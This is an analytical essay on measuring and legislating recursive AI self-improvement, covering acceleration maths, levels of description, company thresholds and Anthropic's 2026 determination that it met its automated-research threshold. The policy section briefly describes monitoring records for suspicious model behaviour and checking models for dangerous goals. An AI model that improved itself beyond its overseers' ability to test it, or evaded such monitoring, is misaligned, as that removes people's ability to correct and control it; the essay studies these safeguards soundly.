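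A very small difference in how quickly trips shorten can decide whether the Zeno condition is met. Suppose that in one laboratory the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years, so the first trip takes a year, the second half a year and the tenth about five weeks. In a second laboratory, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. After ten trips, both laboratories have taken about 2.9 years, and the second is ahead by only ten days. After a million trips, the first laboratory has taken 14.4 years and the second 13.5. Yet the first laboratory's total time grows without limit, so it fails the Zeno condition, while the second completes infinitely many trips in about 101 years.

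Even perfect measurements of a few model generations couldn't tell these laboratories apart, because both conditions depend on the entire future of the process. A laboratory could speed up for ten generations and then reach a minimum generation time, or make little progress for ten generations and then find a way to shorten the loop. A would never reach infinity if its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten points forever, even though growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in the first three months would look explosive.

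Data from a short period are still useful. If each improvement leads to a more than proportionate further improvement, that is some evidence for an explosion. Ord also recommends asking how this relationship is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, but finds bounded acceleration quite plausible. If each generation is 50% better than the last, AI improves 2.25-fold a year with a generation time of six months, fivefold with three months, and 130-fold with one month. Growth is super-exponential while the generation time is falling. If the generation time stops falling at one month, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, until AI approaches some other limit.

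Ruling out infinite growth is not very reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### How long to watch

Judging whether AI is accelerating also requires choosing how far back to look. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days over its whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, using a later update, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. At that rate the horizon grows more than tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year at a doubling time of 210 days.

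These differences come mainly from the choice of years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people needed for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can therefore be fairly confident about the trend in a chosen period without knowing which period best predicts the next one.

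Shrinking doubling times could be the beginning of super-exponential growth, or a single move from one exponential to a faster one when reasoning models arrived. When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. But this comparison covers only the years in the data, and the early part of a hyperbola can look much like an exponential.

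Economic history has the same problem on a much larger scale. The economist Michael Kremer studied population and technology over a million years and, as Ord recounts, found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. For a population P, this gives dP/dt = *k*P², the same equation whose solution became infinite at time 0.5. In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a related model to estimates of world output over about twelve thousand years, and its typical path reached infinity around 2047.

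But growth in the richest countries has looked steady over the last century or so. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, computers and the internet spread. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, so Kremer's equation stopped fitting the data long before the date when it predicts an infinite population. An economist would expect more steady growth from a century of data, but might expect another acceleration from ten thousand years of it. The longer record contains more changes in the growth rate, but its early figures are little more than guesses.

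In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a *slow takeoff* using two time windows instead of one: world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first.

Suppose world output grows by 12%, 15%, 20% and 30% in four successive years, which doubles it. If it then grows by 60% in the fifth year and 100% in the sixth, the takeoff was slow, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. If it instead grows by 3%, 3%, 4% and 10% and then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff was fast, because output rose only 21% over the previous four years.

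Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast compared with current growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which is close to Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, whereas the world economy at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. Christiano's definition specifies the unit, the level and both periods, so people who disagree about AI can agree on what would prove them wrong, though they might have to wait a long time to find out. They could recognise a slow takeoff once output had doubled over four years, but could be certain of a fast one only after output had doubled in a single year.

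## Testing whether a level of description is a good one

Applying Christiano's two time windows to a single company instead of the world economy could give a different answer. Both answers could be correct, but one might be a much better guide to what happens next. Three older ideas, from work on heat, beliefs and wine, help to tell a good level of description from one that is only convenient. With them, one can check whether describing the present at that level is enough to predict the future at the same level, whether the level compresses the facts without losing the predictions that matter, and whether it suits the question.

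### A total that speeds up by itself

Suppose an industry consists of two laboratories. One starts with an output of 90 units of research and grows 10% a year. The other starts with 10 and doubles every year.

| Year | Slow laboratory | Fast laboratory | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 99 | 20 | 119 | 19% |
| 2 | 108.9 | 40 | 148.9 | 25% |
| 3 | 119.8 | 80 | 199.8 | 34% |

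As with the two companies' revenue earlier, the total accelerates although neither laboratory does. Someone who saw only the total might notice that its growth rate rises by about a third each year. That rule predicts growth of 46% and 61% for the next two years, close to the true figures of 46% and 59%. For the seventh year it predicts 108%, but the total grows by only 82%, because it can't grow faster than the fast laboratory.

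A total can also hide an acceleration:

| Year | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 (+20%) | 12 (+20%) | 120 (+20%) |
| 2 | 126 (+17%) | 18 (+50%) | 144 (+20%) |
| 3 | 136.8 (+9%) | 36 (+100%) | 172.8 (+20%) |

The small laboratory is speeding up sharply, perhaps because it is hiring the large laboratory's best researchers, but the industry appears to grow at a constant 20%.

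Using the industry's best result instead of its total doesn't solve the problem. In the first example, the slow laboratory leads for three years, so the best result grows 10% a year. Then the fast laboratory overtakes it, and the best result grows 34% in the fourth year and 100% in the fifth, although neither laboratory has changed its pace.

### Can the level predict its own future?

In the first example, knowing that the total is 100 is not enough to predict next year's total. If the two laboratories had started with 50 each, the total would have risen to 155 instead of 119.

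Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied when a few totals or averages can stand in for many separate variables. Their theory is about complex systems in general, not AI in particular. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained it with the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly.

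Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 14 and 26 degrees, and another has two at 22 and 34. Within hours the rooms settle at about 20 and 28 degrees, and within days both are at 24. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures change from then on.

Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions between its parts are much weaker than those within them. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) later worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strength of the links between the parts.

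The industry in the first example fails this test because a unit of output grows to 1.1 units in a year at one laboratory and to 2 at the other. If researchers moved between the laboratories at the end of every year until both had the same output, the total would grow by 55% every year, and a forecaster could ignore the individual laboratories. Fast mixing makes a total more useful, just as a single temperature describes a room better when the air mixes quickly.

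Simon thought departments in an organisation are much like rooms, because most people communicate with only a few colleagues. But some social groups don't fit neatly inside another. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that labour unions and corporate lobbying groups affect the political process without belonging to the state. A chip supplier that serves several AI companies is in a similar position. Simon made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

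### Does the level compress the facts?

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real or just a convenient way to talk about brains. He began with a simpler case, a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Recording the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with nine dots the wrong colour, it takes fewer bits to describe the bars and list the exceptions, at about ten bits each. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits. If half are wrong at random, describing the bars saves nothing.

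For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has found that description. The same data can contain several real patterns. One person might bet on the next dot using a simple rule that is often wrong, while another uses a complicated rule with fewer errors. Both could get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has the right pattern. Some patterns are still worse than others, and he notes that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them.

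His one example from computing is an imaginary chess program that runs in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of such objects. Predicting the program's next chess move from the rule for single cells would mean following a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Asking what a good player would do takes far less work, although the prediction may be wrong because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the machine.

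By this test, the two laboratories in the first example are a better level of description than their total. Two starting values and two growth rates describe every year exactly. The rule that the total's growth rises by a third each year is shorter, and it would be adequate for an investor with a two-year horizon, but not for anyone who needs to know whether growth will level off.

### Does the level suit the question?

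The philosopher Luciano Floridi doubts that levels exist in the world to be discovered. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, he criticises Simon for treating levels as part of a system's own structure, and Dennett for not stating his assumptions about what exists. Floridi defines a *level of abstraction* as a finite set of *observables*. An observable is a variable with a stated range of possible values and a statement of what it represents.

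A wine taster, for example, records colour, acidity and sweetness. A buyer needs the region, supplier and price, and a cellar manager needs the serving temperature and the number of bottles left. None of these is the only correct description of wine, but a buyer can't find the price of a bottle in the taster's notes.

Among those who proposed these three tests, only Floridi applied his own to AI at any length. His *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* describes a program that learns. The program seems to adapt when we observe only how it responds to its surroundings, but when we read its code, we see that it is simply following rules. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on which observables we choose. The choice also limits what we can ask. The result of a single coin toss can't show whether the coin is fair, but a long list of results can. Similarly, a single year's growth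 can't show acceleration, because detecting it requires at least two growth rates.

Floridi thinks a level of abstraction can be clearly stated and still be a poor one. Someone who could see which column each chess piece was in, but not which row, would have a well-defined level, but captures would seem to happen at random and the game would be almost impossible to follow. We can compare levels by how well they use the data and how well they explain and predict. Our purpose determines which predictions matter, but not whether a level lets us make them.

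### Where an individual ends

Biologists face a similar problem when deciding whether an ant or its colony is the individual. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes to settle it by measuring how much information a system carries from its past into its future. The paper is about biology, but it allows that technological systems might also qualify as individuals.

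They use *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is how many bits of uncertainty about Y disappear once we know X. If S is the system, E its environment and *n* the present moment, two quantities matter most here:

- **A\* = I(S(*n* + 1); S(*n*))** is how much the system's present state helps to predict its next one.
- **nC = I(S(*n* + 1); E(*n*) | S(*n*))** is how much the environment adds to that prediction when we already know the system's state.

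Suppose two companies each have a good or a bad year, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each then copies the other's methods, so its next year is good exactly when the other's last year was good. For either company alone, A\* is 0 bits because its own results don't help predict its next year, and nC is 1 bit because the other company's results fully determine it. For the pair, A\* is 2 bits and nC is 0, so the pair is the better unit.

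One can use the measure to choose a boundary by widening it for as long as doing so improves the prediction. This does not fix the boundary exactly, because A\* never falls when the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues say one would also have to penalize size. This approach is similar to, but more exact than, the earlier suggestion to choose the smallest "self" that contains most of what does the improving.

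An earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) included a condition that the misleading total fails. If a system is sufficient to predict its own future, knowing its past doesn't improve a prediction based on its present. In the first example, the past improves the prediction a great deal, because each total is 3.1 times the previous one minus 2.2 times the one before that. Together, 119 and 100 give 148.9, but 119 alone doesn't determine the next total. When an industry's history improves a forecast that already uses its current total, the total probably leaves out something important, such as how the output divides between companies.

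Prediction alone can't show who influences whom. Two laboratories might improve at the same pace because they buy the same new chips, without learning anything from each other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) deals with an extreme case in cellular automata, such as the Game of Life. Two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so the only way to tell them apart is to change one and see whether the change reaches the other. The equivalent test for companies would be whether a new method at one laboratory changes what another does a few months later.

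### The company or the industry?

AI companies exchange ideas through papers and products, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Companies also use each other's models, for instance when one publishes a model's weights or sells a coding agent that a competitor's engineers use. The company is the better level of description if these exchanges are slow relative to the period being studied, but the faster they are, the better the industry works as the level.

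Reasoning models give a rough indication of how fast methods spread between companies. If they caused both OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, the method took more than a year to have its full effect at the second company. The company would then be a good level of description for a six-month forecast but a poor one for a five-year forecast. This is only one case, however, the cause of the accelerations is disputed, and other methods might spread in weeks.

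What passes between companies also matters. A forecaster can represent the rest of the industry with a single average if a laboratory depends on the others only through the general stock of published methods, but no average will capture the effect of one researcher arriving with a competitor's most valuable method.

Near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, even weak links between laboratories can determine whether gains grow or die out. Burtsev's two laboratories, which could sustain acceleration only together, had strong links. Suppose instead that each gain leads to a further gain 0.95 times as large at the same laboratory and only 0.06 times as large at the other, and that both laboratories start with a gain of 1. Someone who studied one laboratory in isolation would expect its next gain to be 0.95, when it would be 1.01. That error is small, but after ten rounds the forecast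 would be 0.60 and the true figure 1.10, so the laboratory's gains would seem to be dying out when they were growing. Simon's approximation works well here in the short run, but whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the long run.

A single growth rate summarizes the industry well only if the companies grow at similar rates or keep roughly the same shares. At least in revenue, they have done neither, because Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI. Separate figures for a few leading companies would take little more space and avoid the mistake in the first example.

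The company is still the natural level for deciding what one company should do, because it has managers who can change its plans. The industry is the better level for estimating how soon anyone will build a much more capable model. Predicting whether a pause at one company would slow AI progress requires both levels and an estimate of how much other companies learn from that company. The more they learn from it, the more the pause would slow them.

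## Writing a threshold into a safety policy or a law

Anyone who wants a company or a government to act when self-improvement reaches a certain point has to fix the level, the unit and the period in advance, in words that other people will apply later. A useful threshold has four properties:

- **People can observe it.** No company will dismiss all its researchers to find out whether AI could replace them, so a threshold defined that way is hard to check directly.
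- **It comes early enough to act on.** If a company produces a model every four months and needs three models to establish that its pace has doubled, a year has gone by and the company has made two years' worth of progress.
- **It attributes the change to AI.** Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more chips.
- **The party it binds cannot easily reinterpret it.** A word such as "substantial" leaves the decision to whoever applies it.

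These properties conflict. A company that relies on forecasts can act earlier, but outsiders find forecasts harder to check than results. Attributing a change to AI takes judgement, and most of the people who know enough to judge work for the company.

### What the companies' thresholds test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the company's threshold for automated research. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. The company will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds:

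1. **Full substitution.** Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubling must be plausibly due in substantial part to automated research or engineering, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

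The "normal rate" is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. The company adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

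OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 versions) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

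| Company | Replacing or adding a worker | Speeding up progress | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | – | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate | All research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | An engineer as assistant for each researcher | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | – | "Substantially" faster than before | Any team that improves AI |

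A laboratory can reach one company's threshold without reaching another's. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes 10, entirely because of AI. That would satisfy Anthropic's doubling, but OpenAI's "Critical" level would require the time to fall to four weeks. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to decide whether a doubling is substantial. OpenAI's "High" level is much lower than any of these. If Anthropic's staff were right in March that they produced four times as much with AI, Claude was already worth more to each of them than the one extra engineer that level describes.

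The two imaginary laboratories from the discussion of definitions show why Anthropic needs both of its conditions. The laboratory where AI did all the work, but each gain was smaller than the last, would meet the first condition no matter how slow its progress became. Only the second condition could apply to the other laboratory, where growth kept speeding up while people chose every research question.

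### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt without help, but none for AI research. In October 2024 the company turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in effective compute, defined as two years of growth in a single year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in a year. If the ninefold growth in the current policy's example were the true baseline, a company could now meet the threshold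 with less than a tenth of the thousandfold growth.

The February 2026 rewrite kept the idea of doubling, but readers found the language unclear. Anthropic (2026) defined it more clearly in April and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. In July the company revised the threshold again to settle a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 20 points a year, and without AI the pace would have fallen to 10 because ideas are getting harder to find. AI has doubled the pace relative to that scenario, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might keep cancelling each other out.

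That decision brings the threshold close to the idea of self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that it has been hard to put into practice. But the laboratory in the example depends on AI for half of its progress, and any danger in relying on AI that people don't fully understand would exist even if progress weren't accelerating.

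Anthropic has also removed the lower level, so the test is now whether AI could replace the whole research staff instead of an entry-level researcher. The company suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible.

The burden of proof has also shifted. From October 2024, the company had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the current wording, the threshold is met if the company determines that it is. A company that cannot tell how close its models are to the threshold would therefore fail the older test but would not yet have met the newer threshold.

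### A survey of sixteen people

The evidence was already poor in early 2026. Anthropic's February risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of Anthropic's tests were saturated by then.

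With only 16 answers, even a random sample in which everyone said no would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of the whole staff saying yes. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no, and recommended that the company report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR's more basic criticism was that Anthropic had treated full automation as the thing to rule out, when AI could speed up research considerably, and add to the danger, long before it took over everything. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

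### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Between August and November, statements about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | AI speeds up research by less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
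| November 5 | METR's second review | It is plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it, judging by expected models and its overall pace |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15, a week after the latest wording of the threshold took effect. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company expressed less confidence than before.

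The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw both versions, thought the public one understated the acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

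The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. METR's estimate from benchmark scores in November was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody can establish from such evidence which side of 2 a company is on, so the verdict depends on how sure one has to be. METR said only that a crossing by July was *plausible*. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. METR's review therefore contradicts the August report less sharply than headlines might suggest.

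Zinner also compared the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The November 2 version added that this had already happened, but still stated that no current model exceeded the threshold. On November 10 the company dropped the statement about current models. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) adds that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

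Four days after Cotra concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold, the company reached the same conclusion for a different reason. Cotra relied on what METR had observed over the past year. Anthropic said it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The Mythos 5.2 system card and the prospectus do not contradict each other, because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company thinks its research is going. But outsiders cannot check the prospectus's forecasts, because it does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR had also seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's report.

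The clearest statement came in a stock-market filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose a change there promptly.

### The words that carry the disagreement

People can accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about the threshold, because several phrases in its definition have more than one reasonable reading.

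The *baseline* matters most. Suppose a company's score on an index rose by 20 points a year over three generations of models, then by 12 points a year during a slow period, and now rises by 30. Its current pace is 2.5 times that of the slow period and 1.9 times the average of the two earlier rates, but only 1.5 times that of the fast period. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fast period. METR mainly compared against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch near the end. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore not quite the ratio the policy defines, and the correct ratio could be lower.

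A less obvious difficulty is that the baseline period must be free of significant AI contributions, so the faster a company progresses without AI, the more AI can add to its pace before the threshold applies. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Suppose a company's pace rises from 15 points a year to 24 because of better training methods, stays there for three generations, and then reaches 30 because of AI. The pace has doubled from its original level, but it is only a quarter above 24, the fastest rate sustained without AI. To meet the threshold, the company would have to reach 48 points a year.

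Anthropic's definition of *sustained* also requires the earlier rate to last at least three generations but states no minimum for the doubled rate. This affects dprkay's alternative reading of METR's graph, a single jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Anthropic's pace has about doubled if the jump counts towards the new rate, but it is well short of double if only the trend after the jump counts.

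By comparison, the *attributable* requirement is easy to satisfy. The doubling only has to be plausibly due in substantial part to AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the continuing acceleration, and Tadepalli's method attributes about 44% to labour. Most people would call either share substantial. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat the extra computing power that a company buys because its researchers have become faster. Anthropic lists compute among the *other* causes, so on a strict reading the acceleration from this extra computing power would not count, even though AI led to the purchase.

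The last condition matters much more. It requires that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If Anthropic has had only a one-time gain from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggested, the pace will stay at its new level and the threshold has not been met, even if AI plausibly helped. Cotra's two-part paraphrase of the threshold omits this condition, but she argues separately that the acceleration could compound, so she would presumably consider it met. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, which supports her view.

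The phrase *observe or expect* lets a company act without waiting for benchmark scores. Those scores show how good the research was some months ago, and Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A company that had to wait for the scores would always act late. However, a determination based on expectations cannot be confirmed or refuted until the expected models arrive.

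### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic interprets its own threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy for the board to approve. Brinsa quotes the officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, as saying after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

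The policy puts some checks on this power. At least 200 employees must receive the complete risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside body must review whether the company has followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission, can ask for an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not ask for one in August and thinks it should next time, though METR still reviewed the research section of the August report.

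Anthropic revised its research threshold three times in 2026, the last time a week before the date that the August report covered. The revisions look bad, especially given the timing of the last one, but there is no sign that it altered the result. It excluded laboratories whose progress was constant or slowing, and Anthropic's was speeding up. The company eventually declared the threshold met under the new wording.

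The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the older policy as a binary trigger: the company would stop training beyond a certain level unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped this trigger, arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on. He also considers the new policy's exact wording less important than the old one's, because flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle.

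The present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Once the research threshold applies, its own plans are to:

- fund ambitious projects to protect its models against theft by the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
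- examine Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by looking at the model's internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with external review.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the determination. The recommendations for the industry go much further. They call for a strong argument that neither the most powerful states nor insiders, up to the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

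It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
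- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A determination about future models may well mean that Anthropic will soon have such a model. The conditions about competitors are much harder to satisfy, because Anthropic would need to know what OpenAI and Google are about to build and how well those companies can control it.

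The duty to seek external review applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold based on what it expects, but no present model has, a report on present models might not trigger the duty. Anthropic could close this gap by stating that a determination about its overall pace counts for every model it reports on.

A threshold is more useful if the company has worked out beforehand what meeting it implies. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article citing the Financial Times, reported on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. In a filing, Anthropic said it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

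### Thresholds in law

A law can take the interpretation away from the company, but legislators have to choose the same words. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, avoids most of these problems by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can count these operations before training is finished, and nobody has to decide what caused what. But the threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer can reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A laboratory that improved itself through better methods would find it easier to stay under the threshold.

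In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. A ban on traits does not need a baseline or a measurement of pace, and it can apply well before anything dangerous exists. Critics of the bill think it would apply too soon. The Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

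That objection would be hard to remove by choosing better traits. A trait gives early warning only if it appears in systems that are still fairly harmless, so any list of traits that gives enough warning is likely to cover some systems already in use. The usual solution is to attach different consequences to different traits, such as a duty to report when an early trait appears and a ban only when a later one does.

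In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend heavily on the wording. Suppose the law banned "AI that builds better AI" and had to be applied to two cases. In one, a leading company's agents write most of the code and have doubled its pace, while people choose the goals and approve each model. In the other, a student lets a small model train a slightly better small model without help.

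The student has clearly broken the law, although the experiment threatens nobody. The company can argue that its people build the models and that the agents are tools. If lawmakers added "fully autonomously", the company would comply as long as somebody signed off on each model, however little that person understood. If they changed "builds" to "helps to build", they would ban AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time and probably the ordinary use of coding assistants. Adding a minimum level of capability would exempt the student, but it wouldn't settle how much of the work the company's people have to do.

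The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a limit would apply regardless of autonomy or the cause of the growth. It would cover the company with the coding agents if its pace exceeded the limit, but not the student.

| Rule | Company with coding agents | Student's small model |
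|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Applies if its models are large enough | Does not apply |
| Ban on precursor traits | Applies, if the critics are right | Depends on the traits |
| Ban on "AI that builds better AI" | Disputable | Applies |
| Limit on how fast capabilities grow | Applies if it improves too quickly | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's acceleration condition | Applies if the doubling meets every part of the definition | Does not apply |

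A threshold that ignores causes would put the same limit on a company that sped up only by buying chips as on one whose AI was improving itself, even though the first company's acceleration would end when it stopped buying. But if the danger is that capabilities grow faster than anyone can test or prepare for them, the pace matters more than the cause. Leaving out the cause also removes the part of Anthropic's threshold that outsiders find hardest to check.

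The limit would still need a unit. Pretraining loss would have shown no progress between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, while Anthropic's index would have shown a gain of more than 15 points. The limit would also need to remain workable as models improve. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 18-fold in that time, so a fixed maximum that seemed generous when Congress passed the law might forbid every leading model by the time it took effect. A limit on the yearly increase would avoid this problem if the tests could still measure models that strong.

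## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

When a law restricts self-improving AI, the definition of the term determines which companies must comply. In most other arguments about recursive self-improvement, the definition has no such definite consequence, and people who seem to disagree about AI may only disagree about a word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to tell whether a disagreement is only about a word.

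The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Has the man gone round the squirrel? He has been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Once people see that "going round" can mean either passing through those four positions or passing behind the squirrel, the disagreement ends.

Chalmers turns this into a test:

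1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that explains at least part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

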